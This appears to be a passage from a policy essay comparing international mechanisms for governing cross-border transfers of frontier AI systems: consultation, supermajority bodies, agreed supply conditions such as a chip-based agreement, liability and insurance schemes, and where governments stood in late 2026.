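Existing law requires states to notify and consult one another about some cross-border hazards, and an AI agreement could make that process faster and more specific. Each government could name a technical contact. Before licensing a new class of system, an exporting state would send these contacts a summary of the safety tests, give them three weeks to reply, and publish its reasons for the decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A third state might then ask the supplier to offer hosted access instead of the model's weights, or to delay the launch until hospitals have repaired flaws the model has found.

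Requests like these could prevent a lot of harm without stopping the transfer, but they work only if the consulted government has people who understand the summary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews public information on 24 countries. Most had set up institutions to oversee AI but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to its report include Huawei and Alibaba Cloud as well as academics from China and Britain, so some contributors have an interest in what governments do next. A review of public information can also miss what intelligence agencies know. But the gap in reporting is consistent with the Medicare breach, in which Australia waited twelve weeks for a warning.

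A powerful state could accept consultation fairly easily because it keeps the final decision, but for the same reason a third state can't rely on consultation to protect it. The exporting government might listen carefully to an ally that buys its software and send everyone else a brief reply. Consultation is still worth having, mainly because states that are warned can protect themselves and published reasons make a careless approval easier to criticise.

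### A collective body deciding by supermajority

If a body of states decided by two-thirds vote, one careless government couldn't approve a sale alone, and one obstructive government couldn't block it. The body couldn't vote on every customer, but it could set rules for classes of system and leave exporting states to apply them to each sale. For instance, a rule could forbid anyone to hand over the weights of a model that can break into a defended network without human help.

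Voting corrects errors well only if the voters make different ones. In the earlier example, shared evidence was misleading and each government had a 32 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing. About 62 of 193 governments would then vote for the dangerous class of transfers, short of the 129 needed for a two-thirds majority. If the evidence misled 80 per cent of them, about 154 would vote in favour and the rule would pass. A collective body therefore needs tests that don't all come from the supplier. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could summarise evidence for such a body, but a panel that reads published results can't replace people with access to the models.

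One vote per state represents the world's people only roughly. The 129 smallest UN members have less than a tenth of the world's population, so a simple two-thirds rule could in theory let them outvote everyone else. The Montreal Protocol's double majority reduces this problem by requiring support from both richer and poorer countries. A similar rule for AI might require a majority of the states that supply advanced systems and a majority of those that don't. This would give suppliers a collective veto, which would weaken the protection for third states but give suppliers some reason to join.

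How quickly the body could act would depend on how it divided the work. The Montreal Protocol's six-month wait is short for a treaty but may be too slow for AI. UK testers saw Mythos Preview's success rate on one simulated attack double between two rounds of tests in the same year. A small technical committee could suspend a class of transfers for sixty days while the full body decided. The UN Security Council can act faster still and can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. It would therefore be useful against a reckless small importer but nearly useless against the United States or China, which are both permanent members and the two leading AI powers.

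### Agreed conditions on all supply

Governments could instead agree in advance on the conditions for any transfer, whoever the buyer is. A supplier might have to pass independent tests, keep the most dangerous models on its own servers, monitor their use, and report serious incidents to affected states within days. A buyer that wanted a model's weights would have to show that it could protect them and promise not to pass them on.

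Safeguards could make a transfer worthwhile where a veto could only stop it, as the dollar figures used earlier show. A transfer with a $200 million benefit and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster left the world $800 million worse off on average. Suppose safeguards cost the buyer $30 million and cut the chance of disaster by nine-tenths. The expected harm falls to $100 million, and the transfer now leaves the world $70 million better off on average. This depends on the safeguards removing nine-tenths of the risk, and nobody has shown that any set of AI safeguards does.

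In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a version based on computer chips. Governments would require developers to assess the risks before training a very large model, protect it from theft, report on data centre use and submit the finished model to tests. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify each country's rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips.

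Belfield chose chips because inspectors can count them and very few firms make them. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list. He expects only five to ten companies to need close supervision. He concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train capable models with far less computing power or to spread the training over many sites.

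Importer consent also does not cover hosted access. A government can rent access to a foreign model without importing any chips, and its users can attack a hospital through that connection. The chip agreement would still affect anyone running stolen or transferred weights on a large scale. For hosted access, the conditions would have to bind the supplier, and the exporting state would need legal power over remote use, which the United States may lack.

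Licensing decisions can be quick if the conditions are settled beforehand, because an official only has to check each application against them. Writing the conditions and keeping them current is harder. If suppliers wrote them alone, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, third states would depend on the suppliers' goodwill, and the group's exemption for India shows that suppliers can waive a rule for a favoured customer. Alternatively, a treaty could let every party vote on changes, as the Montreal Protocol does.

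Powerful states have accepted conditions of this type before. In 2004 the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, including by controlling exports. The permanent members agreed because terrorists threatened them all, and they may see stolen AI models as a similar threat. They also have a commercial reason to accept conditions that bind their competitors, because a developer that pays for safeguards doesn't want to lose customers to one that doesn't. They are less likely to accept limits on what their own intelligence services can buy or sell.

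### Liability and insurance

In principle, liability could solve the incentive problem without anyone having to approve the transfer. If the supplier had to pay for all the harm, it would refuse to sell in the example, because the expected harm of $1 billion exceeds its $150 million profit. A supplier that could make the system safe cheaply would do so.

This fails for the largest disasters because nobody can pay for them. A company with $1 trillion in assets can't lose more than $1 trillion. If a sale carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the company's expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of the expected damage, so it would still sell for a $150 million profit. Requiring insurance would help only if an insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim.

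The prospects are better for smaller harms. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) distinguishes risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurers can price risks when the victims and losses are easy to identify, and major insurers are already piloting cover for financial losses from chatbot errors. Damage to a hospital network might fit this category if investigators could trace the attack. Tran notes that governments often have to back the insurers for catastrophes such as nuclear accidents. She asks why taxpayers should do the same for AI, which doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does.

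An AI liability treaty might resemble the nuclear ones. Under the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, a plant's operator must pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and it must hold insurance. Victims don't have to work out which of the plant's many suppliers made the mistake. A 1997 revision lets states cap the operator's liability at no less than 300 million International Monetary Fund accounting units (roughly $400 million), so the cap could be as low as one 25,000th of the loss in the example. Copying the rule would also favour developers that sell weights, because the importing state would be the operator and the developer would owe nothing, even if its training had caused the accident.

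States could take on the liability themselves. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space object does on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. If the exporting and importing states were jointly liable for an AI system, a third state could claim from either, and each would have a reason to check the other's safeguards. But Canada knew whose satellite had crashed, whereas the victim of a cyberattack that can't identify the attacker or the system wouldn't know which states to claim from.

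Tran also discusses pooled funds, which can pay victims before anyone settles who was at fault. Suppliers would have to pay into the pool before any harm occurs. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that a fund agreed in 2024 to pay communities for genetic resources was still nearly empty two years later. Companies' contributions to that fund are voluntary, so an AI fund would need a compulsory levy, perhaps a percentage of foreign sales. For claims brought in court, Tran points out that countries differ in whose law applies, how much victims can recover and how well their courts function, so victims in a poor country could receive much less for the same injury.

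Liability requires little information before a transfer but a great deal after harm occurs, and it gives a third state no say until something has gone wrong. Powerful states might accept it for small, traceable losses, since their own hospitals would benefit too, but they have no obvious reason to accept unlimited liability for a pandemic. Liability can therefore pay for some of the harm from AI supply and make suppliers more careful, but it can't replace controls on transfers that might cause a catastrophe.

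### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Arab News reports that Amodei said badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told members that none of them could contain the threat by itself.

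The company leaders' statements carry some weight because the leaders invited limits on their own business. But they can't commit their government, and they called for cooperation in general terms without specifying who should be able to stop a sale. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He promised to encourage the technology, keep America's lead, and have the Justice Department watch it closely. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has long argued for global governance.

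Trump's position rules out, for now, a global body that could overrule an American export licence, but it leaves room for narrower arrangements. Before his meeting with Xi Jinping that week, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. By 25 September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States had announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. These could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two countries, but they give nothing directly to third states.

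Access to evidence is a more immediate obstacle than votes. The UK's AI Security Institute still tests some American models, but it was reportedly excluded from testing Mythos 5.1, which suggests that even a close ally can lose access. An international agency that included rivals of the United States would have much more trouble getting access. Any design that relies on independent tests therefore needs a right of access that the exporting state can't withdraw at will.

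States that import AI systems have some bargaining power. The European Union, Japan, India and others could agree to buy only from suppliers that accept common tests and promise to report incidents. The suppliers want those markets, and the United States would not have to sign the agreement. But each buyer would be tempted to break the agreement for early access to a better model. In the "trusted partners" talks of June 2026, allied governments sought a place on the list. A buyers' agreement would probably start with modest demands, such as prompt incident reports, that no supplier would give up a large market to avoid.

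### Slow, captured or unfair

Many people will think that an international body would handle these decisions worse than the importing state, and there is evidence for that view. Carbon Brief reports that the 2024 biodiversity talks in Colombia ran so late that too few delegates remained to take decisions, and the parties had to finish in Rome months later. The 2026 meeting approved all its major texts, but only after a final session of nearly twelve hours. The next conference is in 2028, and an AI supplier could release several generations of a model between two such meetings.

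The Montreal Protocol is the best example of governments acting together quickly. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments signed the treaty in 1987, and richer countries had stopped almost all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1996. Even that pace would be slow for AI, which is a good reason to have a collective body set general conditions but to leave urgent decisions to exporting governments or a small technical committee.

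Capture of an AI body is harder to prevent, because the companies and states it would supervise know the most about the systems. An exporting state could press for thresholds that its own models meet and its competitors' models don't. Requiring published reasons and independent testing would make this easier to spot, but a government that can send fifty specialists to a meeting would still have an advantage over most countries, which send one diplomat.

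The most serious worry is the effect on poorer states. Nuclear rules have long divided countries that have the technology from those that must ask for it, although Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a state without certified regulation would get no advanced chips, and the states with the fewest officials would find certification hardest. A rich country could use safety as a pretext for keeping its lead, and Trump's promise to stay ahead of "everyone else" won't reassure a health ministry waiting for permission to import chips.

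Belfield anticipates part of this by giving his agency a second task, to promote research and share access and benefits. Such promises often go unfunded. Developed countries missed their target of raising at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and an AI agreement could easily fall short too. Writing the help into the conditions themselves would be better. Suppliers could offer poorer countries restricted hosted access for hospitals and software repair without waiting for certification, because such access carries much less risk than weights. Certification for anything more dangerous could come with trained staff and money, much as Montreal's fund pays for new factory equipment. A levy on sales could fund this help.

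Poorer countries also lose when the importing state decides alone. Most will be third states to far more AI transfers than they receive, and their hospitals are less likely to have staff who can stop an attack or restore the records afterwards. Such a government has reason to want cheaper access for its own clinics and a vote on the conditions under which its neighbours buy. Under the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, a majority of developing countries can block a change richer ones want, so they could refuse new limits until the money for compliance was in place.
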